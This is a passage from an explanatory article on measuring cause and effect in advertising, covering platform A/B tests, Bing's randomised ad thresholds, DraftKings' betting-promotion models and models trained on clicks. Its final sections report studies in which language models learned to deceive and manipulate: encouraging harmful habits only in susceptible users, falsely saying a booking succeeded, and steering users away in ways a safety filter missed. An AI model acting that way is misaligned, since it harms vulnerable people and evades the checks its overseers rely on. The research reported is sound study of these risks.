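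Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Braun and Schwartz give a milder example with two types of user, where one ad has the larger effect on both types but still scores lower overall, 20 to 24. The reversal requires only a small difference between the ads, a large difference between the types of user, and a delivery system that shows the weaker ad to more of the users who respond strongly.

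A control group for each ad gives a sound estimate of how the urgent ad affected the people who saw it and how the calm ad affected a different set of people, but comparing the two estimates still mixes the effect of the message with differences between the audiences. No setting reliably makes the audiences match. Some researchers have suggested asking the platform to maximize reach instead of purchases, but Braun and Schwartz regard that as conjecture, and delivery was also skewed under that objective in the invisible-picture experiment.

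A platform could in principle show both ads in a test to the same mix of people. But it would sell fewer results during the test, and it would let advertisers measure how much the targeting algorithm contributes. An insider at one platform told Braun and Schwartz that disabling uneven delivery would take two to three years of engineering work.

The misunderstanding has spread to academic research. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, warn that marketing researchers increasingly rely on these tests even though the platforms do not truly assign ads to people at random. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), a summary of Braun and Schwartz's study, the American Marketing Association asks academics to disclose the problem when they use such results as scientific evidence. For example, a published study could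 conclude that anxious wording persuades people when the ad did well because the platform showed it to anxious people.

### How engineers at Bing used randomness

People who run an ad system can learn more about cause and effect in it than its advertisers can, because they know how most of it works and can change it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) show how to learn about cause and effect in the system that placed ads on Microsoft's Bing search engine.

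Microsoft's engineers began with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. The user's search determines which ads are eligible and helps determine the advertisers' bids. The system scores the ads, then uses the scores and bids to decide which ads to show, where to put them and what to charge. The user sees the page and may click on an ad. Clicks and prices determine revenue. Microsoft's software carries out most of these steps, so the engineers could draw those arrows from the code. They had no code for how users decide whether to click or how advertisers decide what to bid.

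The graph helps to catch false conclusions. In one example from the paper, when pages are grouped by the top ad's score, people click on the top ad less often if the second ad has a high score. Where the top ad has a low score, the click rate is 4.8% with a high-scoring second ad and 5.1% with a low-scoring one. Where the top ad has a high score, the rates are 15.6% and 18.1%. Across all pages, however, the rates are 7.5% and 6.2%, which makes a high-scoring second ad appear to help the first. These overall rates mislead because a search by someone who wants to buy something tends to bring up high-scoring ads in both places.

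Dividing the pages this way works only if the engineers know what to divide by. Randomisation avoids that requirement. Bing put an ad above the search results only if it passed a threshold, and Bottou and colleagues varied the threshold slightly at random from page to page. This variation was unrelated to what users wanted, so any difference in clicks had to come from the threshold.

The random variation also lets engineers estimate the effect of settings they never ran as a separate test. They give each page in the log a weight:

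weight = probability of this page's threshold under the new setting ÷ its probability under the setting actually used

Engineers can estimate how many clicks a new setting would have produced by taking a weighted average of the clicks already recorded. Suppose the system chose between a low and a high threshold by coin toss, and pages with the low threshold got 6 clicks per 100 and pages with the high one got 4. To estimate the result of using the low threshold 80% of the time, the engineers give low-threshold pages a weight of 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) and high-threshold pages a weight of 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5). The estimate is 5.6 clicks per 100 pages.

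With one randomised log, the engineers could estimate how many ads a page would have carried, how many clicks those ads would have drawn and how much revenue they would have earned under many different thresholds. An ordinary A/B test measures only the versions it includes. The method fails for a threshold the system never tried, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. For a threshold it rarely tried, a few pages get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. Advertisers may also change their bids in the weeks after Bing changes how it places ads, so Bottou and colleagues analyse that slower response separately.

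This is causal knowledge, but the engineers get it from the graph and the random variation they added, not from the click model. It covers only outcomes recorded in the log. If the log included missed loan payments, the engineers could use the same weights to estimate how the threshold affects those too.

### Does good performance require a causal model?

A very good ad system might have to learn about causes whether or not its engineers intend it to. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, roughly, a system must have learned a causal model of its environment if it would keep making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The result holds for any training method and any internal design.

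Suppose an ad system learns to show umbrella ads when it's raining, and its data include both the rain and how wet the pavements are. On ordinary days, either one is a good guide to when people will buy umbrellas. But if the city starts hosing down its pavements every morning, a system that relies on wet pavements will advertise umbrellas in the sunshine. To choose correctly on rainy days, on hosed days and under every other change of this kind, a system must in effect distinguish the cause of umbrella sales from something that merely accompanies it. The proof shows that someone who knew the system's goal and could see its choice under every such change could work out the causal graph from the choices alone.

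The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since a system that always does best with the same ad has nothing to learn. It also assumes that the decision affects the goal directly, without changing anything else the goal depends on. The changes must include a wide range of interventions on each relevant variable, and combinations of these. The result also excludes some rare, finely balanced environments. If the system's decisions are only nearly optimal, they reveal only an approximate model.

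A click model that is constantly retrained doesn't fit this description well. After a change such as the cold spell that broke the homeowners' boilers, the model predicts badly until it is retrained on new data. Even over a year of daily retraining, each day's version only has to fit recent conditions, and it can do that using correlates such as wet pavements as well as causes such as rain. So the theorem gives no reason to think such a model has learned causes. It doesn't rule this out either, because a large model trained on many countries and seasons might pick up some causal structure without being robust enough for the theorem to apply.

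Even a perfectly robust click system would need to model only what causes clicks. In the job-loss example, that includes the loss of a job, so the system would have to represent the hidden category in some form. It would not have to represent whether the loan ruins the borrower, because that happens after the click. (Both points are inferences from the theorem, which says nothing about advertising.)

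The ruin could affect later clicks, since someone with one bad loan may be more likely to click on an ad for another. The ad would then have changed something the goal depends on, and the theorem's second assumption would fail. *General agents contain world models* (2025) deals with decisions that play out over many steps. It finds that a system can act optimally for the immediate result without learning how its actions change the state of the world. An ad auction that scores each slot by the expected response is close to this case. It could in principle rank ads perfectly without a model of what happens to Ben after he signs up for his loan.

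### Is prediction enough for a business?

Many people in advertising would say that a company can run the ad that does best without knowing why it works, just as doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. In their view, a company can make its decisions by using predictions to choose the audience and experiments to check the sales.

Braun and Schwartz largely support using A-B tests to choose which ad to run on the same platform with the same settings. They advise these advertisers to "carry on using available A-B testing tools." The advertiser is buying the message and the targeting together, so a test that measures them together is the right one. The result can still mislead if the delivery system changes between the test and the full campaign, or if the advertiser applies it elsewhere, such as on television.

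The eBay and Facebook studies support part of this view. Randomisation alone corrected large errors, without anyone having to explain why frequent customers ignore ads. But the studies also show that experiments are essential, since with prediction alone eBay would have kept paying to advertise to customers it already had. A company can go further and train its model on uplift, as one of the betting firms in the next section did.

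An ad that suits a business can still hurt its customers. If the lender follows Braun and Schwartz's advice correctly, it will run the urgent ad, which brings in more than three times as many clicks and does far more harm. The lender would be right that the urgent ad, together with the audience the platform finds for it, causes more clicks.

An experiment can also measure harm, if someone records it. The lender could withhold its ad from a random part of the audience and compare how many people in each group had serious debts six months later. It wouldn't need to know that job loss was the reason, but it would need data from a credit bureau, because its own records don't cover people who never borrowed from it.

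Testing whether a loan ad causes harm is far easier if the lender knows who it might harm and why. Suppose 1% of the audience has just lost a job, and the ad raises their rate of serious debt from 10% to 15% but doesn't change anyone else's. If 1% of the whole audience would have had serious debts without the ad, the overall rate rises only to 1.05%, and detecting that takes about 640,000 people in each half of the experiment. A lender that knew to look at people who had just lost a job would need only about 700 of them in each half.

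## Betting promotions at DraftKings and Sky Bet

A betting company has much better evidence about harm than a lender with a log of clicks. It can see every deposit, bet and withdrawal, so it can measure how much more a customer loses after getting a bonus, and it may notice when a customer's gambling is getting out of control. On 19 September 2026, The New York Times published an investigation into how DraftKings, one of the largest US betting companies, used this kind of data. *Insiders Say Sports Gambling Giant Specifically Targets Bettors*, published by the conservative news site The Western Journal, reports that the Times interviewed more than 40 former employees and drew on internal memos, presentations, chat messages and betting records from experiments on customers.

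A DraftKings spokesman said the newspaper's investigation rested on a false premise, according to El Diario NY's *DraftKings usó IA para identificar a los apostadores que más perdían* (2026).

### The elasticity score

In 2025, DraftKings took in about $8.7 billion in gross revenue from sports betting and online casino games and gave out about $3 billion in promotions, such as free bets and deposit bonuses. The Times cited these figures from Citizens Bank. Internal documents suggest that the company had not previously known which customers were worth the expense, according to CzechCrunch's account of the investigation, *AI pomáhá sázkovému kolosu vytipovat problémové gamblery*.

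In mid-2023, DraftKings asked Jayden Butts, a data analyst, to test a model meant to answer that question for its online casino. Data scientists had trained the model on historical data. Each week it used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". El Diario NY lists the frequency of bets, account balances and losses among the data the model used. The test covered about 5,000 casino customers, and DraftKings later used the system more widely.

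In economics, elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, such as how much sales rise when the price falls. Here the company offers a bonus, and the response is how much more the customer bets and loses. None of the accounts gives the model's formula. But Butts told the Times that the core question was whether a person would "give us more than we're giving them", which can be written as:

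gain from a promotion = extra loss it causes − cost of the promotion

For example, a customer might lose $30 in a normal week and $80 in a week with a $20 bonus. The bonus causes $50 in extra losses, so the company gains $30 after paying for the bonus.

Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes a Times article reporting that DraftKings classed customers with below-average scores as "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. The company increasingly directed promotions to the other customers. According to a 2023 memo, revenue from online slot machines was the most elastic. Six former employees said the company later refined similar methods for sports betting. An executive told investors that data science had improved margins on promotion-driven bets by 13% in 2025. That figure doesn't show how much more customers lost, because margins also improve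 when a company stops giving bonuses to people who would have bet anyway.

The score ranks customers by how much a bonus would increase their betting, not by how much they lose in total, as some accounts describe it. Someone who loses $1,000 every week with or without a bonus is very profitable, but giving that person a $20 bonus wastes $20. However, an anonymous former analyst described the policy to the Times as "If you lose more, we give you more", which sounds closer to a ranking by total losses. The two rankings may overlap a good deal in practice, since people who already bet heavily can also increase their bets by more.

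DraftKings said in its statement that it aims promotions at customers with "sustained, engaged use of our platform" and does not choose them by their losses. This could be true even if the company ranked customers by how much it expected a bonus to make them lose, but it is harder to reconcile with the report that the model's inputs included past losses. DraftKings has since issued a broader denial. According to *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026), the company told three Democratic lawmakers that it does not target people who are likely to lose, but withheld figures on losses and revenue.

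Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gaming officer, told the Times that the tools are no different from those other companies use to attract customers. That may well be true of the method, but "sustained, engaged use" describes both someone who enjoys betting every weekend and someone who can't stop.

### What the score can show about cause

The elasticity score is meant to estimate uplift, not just the chance of a response. How well it estimates a causal effect depends on the data used to produce it.

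Historical data alone could mislead the model. Suppose a casino used to send bonuses mainly to people who had just made a deposit. Those people would have lost more than other customers that week even without a bonus, so a model trained on these records could overestimate how much the bonus increased losses. eBay's ordinary sales data led to a similar overestimate of how much its search ads increased sales.

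A test on real customers can correct this if the company assigns bonuses at random. The documents included records from experiments, which suggests DraftKings had some evidence of this kind, but the published accounts do not describe how it assigned bonuses in the 2023 test.

The size of the test also matters. Suppose half of the 5,000 customers got a bonus at random, and weekly losses had a standard deviation of $300. The test could reliably detect an average effect of about $24 a week. Among the 500 customers with the highest scores, the effect would have to be about $75 a week to be detected as reliably. A few very large losses could make the real results noisier. The company could therefore have good evidence that bonuses increase losses on average but much weaker evidence about any one customer's score.

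### Two customers with the same score

Even a perfectly accurate score would not show why a bonus has its effect. The two customers in this invented example respond identically.

| | Plays for fun | Is trying to win back losses |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly loss without a bonus | $30 | $30 |
| Weekly loss with a $20 bonus | $80 | $80 |
| Extra loss | $50 | $50 |
| Company's gain after the cost of the bonus | $30 | $30 |
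| What the extra $50 would have paid for | A concert ticket | Part of the rent |
| View of the bonus a month later | Glad to have had it | Wishes it had never come |

The score depends only on the first four rows, while the harm depends on the last two. Kalani described DraftKings' customers as people who bet within their means "for entertainment and betting for fun". That is a reasonable defence of the bonus for the first customer, who spent $50 on an enjoyable evening, but not for the second, although the company earns the same $30 from both.

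A betting company's data can help distinguish the two customers in the table, unlike the click log in the job-loss example. The second customer may deposit money five times in one night, raise the stakes after each loss, or cancel a withdrawal to keep playing. The company records these actions, but they are lost when a model reduces each customer to one number for expected gain. Separating the two customers would take a second model, trained to predict harm.

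### Is a problem gambler the best investment?

Butts, who tested the model, told the Times that it looked for traits that "indicate a good investment". He added that, on purely financial logic, the best investment would be a problem gambler. The accounts present this as his own conclusion and don't cite a measurement to support it. DraftKings has not published the facts needed to check the claim.

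A bookmaker can get most of its revenue from a very small share of its customers. *Inside the Algorithms Sportsbooks Use to Track Bettors* (Pompliano, 2026) cites figures from The Wall Street Journal on PointsBet, a bookmaker that Fanatics acquired in 2023. VIPs made up 0.5% of PointsBet's customers but generated more than 70% of its revenue in 2019 and 2020, so the average VIP brought in at least 460 times as much as the average ordinary customer. These figures don't show how much of the money came from people with gambling problems, because a VIP is anyone who spends a lot, including rich people who can easily afford it.

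Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range from 22% to 60%. This makes the finding about online slots at DraftKings more worrying. However, gaming machines in Australian pubs and clubs differ from an American betting app, and problem gamblers' large share of spending doesn't imply that they respond strongly to bonuses.

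Some of the heaviest gamblers might have low scores. Someone in the middle of a binge may lose $500 this week whatever the company sends, so a $20 bonus would bring in no extra money. Someone who stopped gambling two weeks ago would lose nothing without an offer. If the bonus has a one in ten chance of causing a relapse that costs them $1,000, their expected loss is $100, and the company gains $80 after subtracting the bonus. A model trained on uplift could therefore rank someone who is trying to quit above someone who is still gambling heavily. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has reported that DraftKings' model did this.

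Bryan Biehl lost nearly $70,000 gambling online, more than half of it with DraftKings, and began treatment in late 2024. Emails that the Times reviewed show that DraftKings sent him 40 promotions in the first two weeks of December, almost three a day. He gambled for the last time on Christmas Eve and then signed up to exclusion lists that blocked his access to betting apps. The emails don't show that a model singled him out, since DraftKings might have sent many of the same offers to everyone.

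According to Defector, a former employee of DraftKings' rival FanDuel told CBS News that FanDuel had deliberately used customer data to find people who were taking a break from betting and draw them back. Joe Maloney, president of the industry group Sports Betting Alliance, responded that problem gamblers are rare and that FanDuel's customers can set their own limits on bets and deposits.

For ProPublica's *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, a journalist spent ten weeks betting on the DraftKings app, much of that time imitating someone who had lost control. He lost $1,800 in one night by chasing his losses with bigger bets, and the next day the company invited him to try out for its VIP programme. Later, when his losses over 24 hours approached $4,500, the app prompted him to take a break. He limited himself to two hours a day and $100 in deposits, and half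 an hour later he got the first of four promotional alerts that day.

This is a single account, and the alerts may have gone to many other customers. But it shows that the app could recognise a heavy loss and that promotions continued after the customer had asked for limits. The company could stop this by pausing promotions for anyone who sets a limit, which wouldn't require understanding why he gambled.

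Whether a problem gambler is a good investment also depends on how far ahead the company looks. Suppose promotions earn the company $80 a week from a problem gambler who runs out of money after 20 weeks, and $15 a week from a casual customer who stays for three years. The problem gambler brings in $1,600 and the casual customer $2,340. A model that predicts only the next week's revenue would rank the problem gambler far higher, so its score would be a poor proxy even for the company's long-term revenue. But if the problem gambler lasted 30 weeks, he would bring in $2,400 and be the more profitable customer over the long term too.

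Butts's claim is therefore plausible for some problem gamblers but unlikely to hold for all. DraftKings could test it by checking whether bonuses had a larger effect on customers who later excluded themselves than on other customers.

### The safeguards and the shelved harm model

Two other former analysts who worked on promotional models told the Times they had feared that the models would target the most vulnerable gamblers. Both asked for safeguards in the models but did not get them. According to The Western Journal and CzechCrunch, the company told them that protecting customers was another division's job, while Defector reports that they were told not to add any protections.

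About 50 of DraftKings' 5,000 employees work in the division responsible for protecting customers. It offers spending limits and account blocks and monitors suspicious deposits. According to CzechCrunch, this system reacts only once problems are visible and relies on customers to recognise that they need help. Mark Gottlieb, a lawyer who has worked on lawsuits against betting companies, told the Times that people struggling with addiction are unlikely to respond to a rational suggestion that gambling is bad for them.

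In mid-2024, Nestor Hernandez, a data scientist at DraftKings, started work on a model to predict trouble days or weeks in advance. It used the same betting data as the marketing models, including deposits, withdrawals and attempts to win back losses. Hernandez left that November for personal reasons, and the work continued under Jake Shannin. His team concluded that even simple rules gave a "better-than-guessing sense" of whether a customer would need an intervention.

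The team was due to present the model to Kalani and other officials in early 2025, but the company cancelled the meeting on the day and shelved the project. Two former employees said DraftKings had also shelved two other attempts to build a similar model. Kalani told the Times that the company's leaders had made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling. She said the technology "wasn't evidence-based" and the existing system was better. The company added that it prefers approaches shown to help customers over technology for its own sake.

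This objection has some force. "Better than guessing" is a low standard, and accurately predicting a problem does not show that intervening will help. False alarms would also be common. Suppose 1% of 100,000 customers will soon need an intervention, and the model flags 60% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag 600 people who need help and 4,950 who don't. Its warnings would be a poor basis for closing accounts, since only about one in nine would be correct.

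The model might still be a good basis for withholding bonuses, because a customer flagged by mistake would lose only a free bet. The company would lose more. If each bonus earns $30, withholding it from the 4,950 people who didn't need help would cost about $150,000, or roughly $250 for each person correctly identified. The published accounts don't show that DraftKings rejected the model because of such a cost, and the company has no known revenue limit like the one described in Meta's documents on scam ads.

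DraftKings could also have gathered the missing evidence by withholding promotions from a random half of the customers the model flagged, then comparing how many in each half later lost heavily or excluded themselves. The lack of evidence is a good reason to delay using the harm model widely but a weaker reason not to test it, since the company was willing to test a marketing model on thousands of customers to find out whether bonuses were profitable.

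Some competitors have chosen differently: FanDuel, Fanatics and PrizePicks use outside companies' tools to detect risky gambling. Phil Sherwood, who heads responsible gaming at PrizePicks, said he could not honestly claim to be doing the best for players without such tools. That doesn't prove the tools work, and FanDuel's use of one doesn't refute the former employee's claims about the company's marketing.

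### Lawsuits and inquiries in the United States

About two weeks after the Times investigation, news sites reported that a bettor had filed a proposed class action against DraftKings in Boston. A court had not yet agreed that the bettor could sue on behalf of other customers. The suit alleges that the company used customers' data to find the gamblers most likely to lose and sent them more promotions (Tupikova, 2026, *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers*). These allegations may rest partly on the newspaper's reporting, in which case they would not independently confirm it.

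Massachusetts was also investigating DraftKings at the start of October, and regulators in Maine were monitoring the situation, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). Massachusetts officials were considering how to oversee such systems, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit* (2026). DraftKings denied wrongdoing, and neither article reports a finding against it.

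According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427*, the city of Baltimore separately sued DraftKings and FanDuel, alleging that they used machine learning, personalised promotions, push notifications and VIP programmes to identify and exploit vulnerable bettors, including people with signs of a gambling disorder.

A court or regulator could settle some of these disputes by obtaining the company's records. The training data and code would show what the elasticity model predicted. A list of promotions sent to people who later excluded themselves would show whether the system concentrated offers on them, even if nobody at the company intended it.

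A federal bill, the SAFE Bet Act, would prohibit betting companies from using AI to track people's habits and offer them individual promotions. Like Pinterest's ban on weight-loss ads, this would not require anyone to identify the people at risk. They would still receive bonuses offered to everyone, but no model would target them with extra ones. Depending on the bill's final wording, the ban on tracking could also stop companies from using models that predict harm, because those models need the same records.

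### Consent in RTM v Bonne Terre

The English court case *RTM v Bonne Terre* raises the question of whether a gambler can validly agree to marketing if addiction has impaired his judgment. The claimant, whom the court called RTM, is a recovering gambling addict. Bonne Terre is a company behind Sky Betting and Gaming, which runs the bookmaker Sky Bet. RTM argued that the company gathered extensive data on his use of its sites, partly through cookies (small files that let a website recognise a visitor), and used it to profile him and send him personalised marketing emails. He said that he could not resist the emails and that they fed his compulsive gambling.

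Under UK data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM's consent to the cookies and the direct marketing did not meet this standard. She considered his state of mind and how freely he had been able to choose, as well as what he had clicked. The profiling was also unlawful because it depended on the data from the cookies and served the marketing. She based the ruling on RTM's circumstances and did not hold that every customer's consent was invalid.

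In April 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed her ruling on consent, so neither companies nor gamblers can now rely on the 2025 judgment on this point. The rest of RTM's claim returns to the High Court. The reversal is not a finding that the emails did him no harm. Data protection law also requires companies to use personal data fairly, whether or not a person consented.

There is a good argument for considering the gambler's state of mind, because the law requires consent so that people can control what companies do with their data. If someone ticks a box because he is desperate to get to the next bet, that shows very little about whether he wants a company to study his gambling and send him offers. He may want the offers at midnight and regret them the next morning, and a company that needs only one tick can act on whichever choice suits it.

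The opposing argument is that a company can see that a customer ticked the box but can't see their state of mind. Suppose 2% of customers have a gambling addiction, and 90% of them agree to marketing, compared with 60% of everyone else. Only about 3% of those who agree are then addicted, so the company learns almost nothing about addiction from the tick. If consent could be invalid because of a condition the company couldn't detect, no company could be sure its marketing was legal. Such a rule also risks treating everyone with an addiction as unable to make decisions, when many manage most of their affairs well.

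The law could take a middle course and hold a company responsible for what it knows, but this could discourage companies from finding out. A bookmaker that built a harm predictor would have a record of flagging a customer before sending the next bonus, while one that shelved the model could say it had not known. A rule based on what a company could reasonably have known would reduce the advantage of not knowing. It would also make Shannin's finding about simple rules relevant, since a bookmaker could hardly call the problem undetectable if a few rules applied to its own records would have identified many of the people at risk.

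## Language models trained on audience response

In the cases so far, software mostly chose who got an ad or a bonus offer, and people wrote the words. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the message as well. A company can also train one on readers' responses to produce the wording that gets the most clicks. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

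### How Meta trained a model on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model of this kind. An advertiser types an ad, and the model suggests other versions of the text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions at once. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

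The scores came from old ads. Many advertisers had written several texts for one ad while keeping the picture, title and targeting the same. Meta's engineers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner. They used only texts with at least 2,000 views, which gave them about seven million pairs.

They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text a score. The gap between two scores gives the probability that one text beats the other:

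P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded winners, using the same log loss as a click model. On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

AdLlama then wrote new versions of ads, the reward model scored them, and training pushed AdLlama to maximise

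score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length)

The numbers β and α set the strength of two penalties. The distance penalty keeps the wording close to what the model would have written before this training, and the length penalty counters a drift towards long ads. Even with both penalties, the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant while its scores kept rising, a case of Goodhart's law. The engineers therefore used an earlier version of the model, which they chose with the help of a second reward model and a small set of human ratings. These checks can catch bad writing, but a fluent ad that misleads people might pass both.

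Differences in clicks between paired texts may partly reflect how the ads were delivered, though Jiang and colleagues attribute them to the text alone. The tool that ran the ads automatically favoured the better performers, and two texts may have reached different people, as in the A/B tests that Braun and Schwartz studied. If an urgent loan ad got more clicks because it reached more people who had just lost a job, the reward model would learn to score urgent wording higher, and AdLlama would then suggest it to other lenders.

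### What the live test measured

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave half of them AdLlama and the other half a model trained only to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama got a click rate 6.7% higher, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%.

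Because Meta assigned the models at random, the test is good evidence that access to AdLlama caused the extra clicks, but it doesn't show how. The new wording may have persuaded more of the same people to click, or the delivery system may have shown the ads to people who responded more strongly to it. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which gave the delivery system more to choose from.

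Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views, and the number of ads and variations, but not whether the ads were accurate or buyers were satisfied. They call the click rate a proxy for purchases, which they considered too rare to train on. Advertisers still had to approve each text, which gives some protection against false claims because they know what they sell. But they don't know who will see the ad or what state those people will be in.

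### Sales pitches for simulated buyers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether a model trained to win customers also becomes less honest, which Meta's test did not measure. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from real Amazon descriptions of electronics, with instructions to stay true to the descriptions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 buyers who each chose between two pitches. One set of buyers had short biographies, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Another set had only an age, sex, education, income and the type of area they lived in.

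El and Zou compared two ways of training on the buyers' choices. "Winners only" trains the model to write more like the pitches that most buyers preferred. "Winners and reasons" also trains it to predict what each buyer thought of the two pitches. They had GPT-4o look for deception in pitches for 1,024 new products. The table shows how often the trained model's pitch beat the original model's, and the share of pitches GPT-4o flagged as deceptive.

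| Buyers | Model and training | Sales won against the original | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama, winners only | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Biographies | Llama, winners and reasons | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Biographies | Qwen, winners only | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Biographies | Qwen, winners and reasons | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Demographics | Llama, winners only | 58.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
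| Demographics | Llama, winners and reasons | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Demographics | Qwen, winners only | 54.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Demographics | Qwen, winners and reasons | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The paper's best-known claim is that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These two figures come from different training methods, shown in the first two rows of the table. The 14% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more per thousand. GPT-4o graded the pitches in three rounds, and in two of them it flagged the same share before and after training. The sixth row is better evidence of a rise, because the flagged share increased in all three rounds.

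Overall, the results suggest that this training makes deception somewhat more common, but they don't show that success requires deception. With the biographical buyers, Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without selling noticeably better. With the demographic buyers, the same model won 57.8% of sales with almost no increase in deception. El and Zou also tested election speeches and social media posts, where results depended heavily on the audience and the model. Invented figures nearly tripled in Qwen's posts under one form of training but became less common in Llama's.

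Automated grading adds more doubt. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 sales pitches with human judgements. GPT-4o missed two of the ten pitches that people judged deceptive and flagged none of the ten they judged honest. But ten honest pitches are too few to rule out occasional false alarms, which matter a lot when deception is this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, there would be about ten false alarms per thousand pitches, nearly half of the pitches by Llama that it flagged before training.

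The simulated buyers also had no way to detect false claims. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could penalise invented claims, and a customer might return the case and leave a bad review. However, a system trained only on clicks would not register those penalties either, because people click before the product arrives.

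El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to 38 paid participants, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices. This is evidence that the simulation reflects what appeals to people, although the significance test treats each person's two dozen or so answers as independent. The comparison didn't test whether the preferred pitches were more deceptive.

### Two users in a hundred

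El and Zou's models wrote one pitch for all 20 buyers, but a chatbot can give each user a different answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an earlier study by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), shows why this matters. They trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, starting with a Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of the test conversations. In each round, they trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new ratings.

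In one set of conversations, users asked for help with problems such as gambling, overspending or drinking. The model could read a short profile of each user. Most profiles described someone independent, but some described a person who was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The gullible or dependent users rated the model higher when it encouraged the habit, while the others preferred sound advice.

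Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. It gave opposite advice to two users who differed only in character. The effect persisted when the profiles did not say that the susceptible users were gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues. As in the ad systems, the category was hidden, but here it determined the answer a user received rather than the ad.

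An example with invented figures shows why a small group is enough. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 59.4% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 60.6% |

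A model that can't tell users apart does far better by giving sound advice. Once it can tell them apart, training rewards it for treating susceptible users badly, even though this raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues wrote the profiles and designed the feedback so that some users would reward harmful advice. The study therefore shows how such feedback affects a model in training, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters, though these are also small by the standards of 2026. They cite a study by Wen and others in which real people rated answers to factual and coding questions, and training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters. El and Zou's later work raises the same general concern about sales, but it doesn't replicate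 the targeting result because their models could not tailor a pitch to the reader.

### The remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in standard safety data, in which harmless answers are rewarded. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the models could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In another test, users asked the model to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool failed. Without the filter, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. That is harder for a filter to recognise, because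 a good assistant might also mention the weather.

Standard tests missed much of the problem. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't make the therapy-style conversations much safer. A general test contains few of the cues that mark a susceptible user, so it rarely triggers the harmful answers. The company that trains the model could look for such answers in its own users' conversations, but an outside tester usually can't see those conversations.

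### Finding susceptible people and making them

In the therapy-style conversations, the model found users who were already susceptible. A system can raise its click rate this way or by changing people so that they respond more. Changing people also increases the number who can be harmed.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study how a system meant only to predict clicks can end up causing auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A news service can change who its readers are by driving moderate readers away with inflammatory stories. It can also change what individual readers want, for instance if seeing a false story makes similar stories more believable to them.

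Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service in which seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic. In the ordinary version, a model learned to predict clicks one at a time. In the other version, 20 models ran in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate models replaced the least accurate ones. This selection produced better predictions sooner, and it changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the change in interests into the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real readers. But the experiment shows that a new training method can increase such changes even when the stated goal stays the same.

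One reason is the timescale over which models are judged. A model judged on each prediction separately is not rewarded for making later predictions easier, but selection over a longer period favours models whose earlier choices happened to do so.

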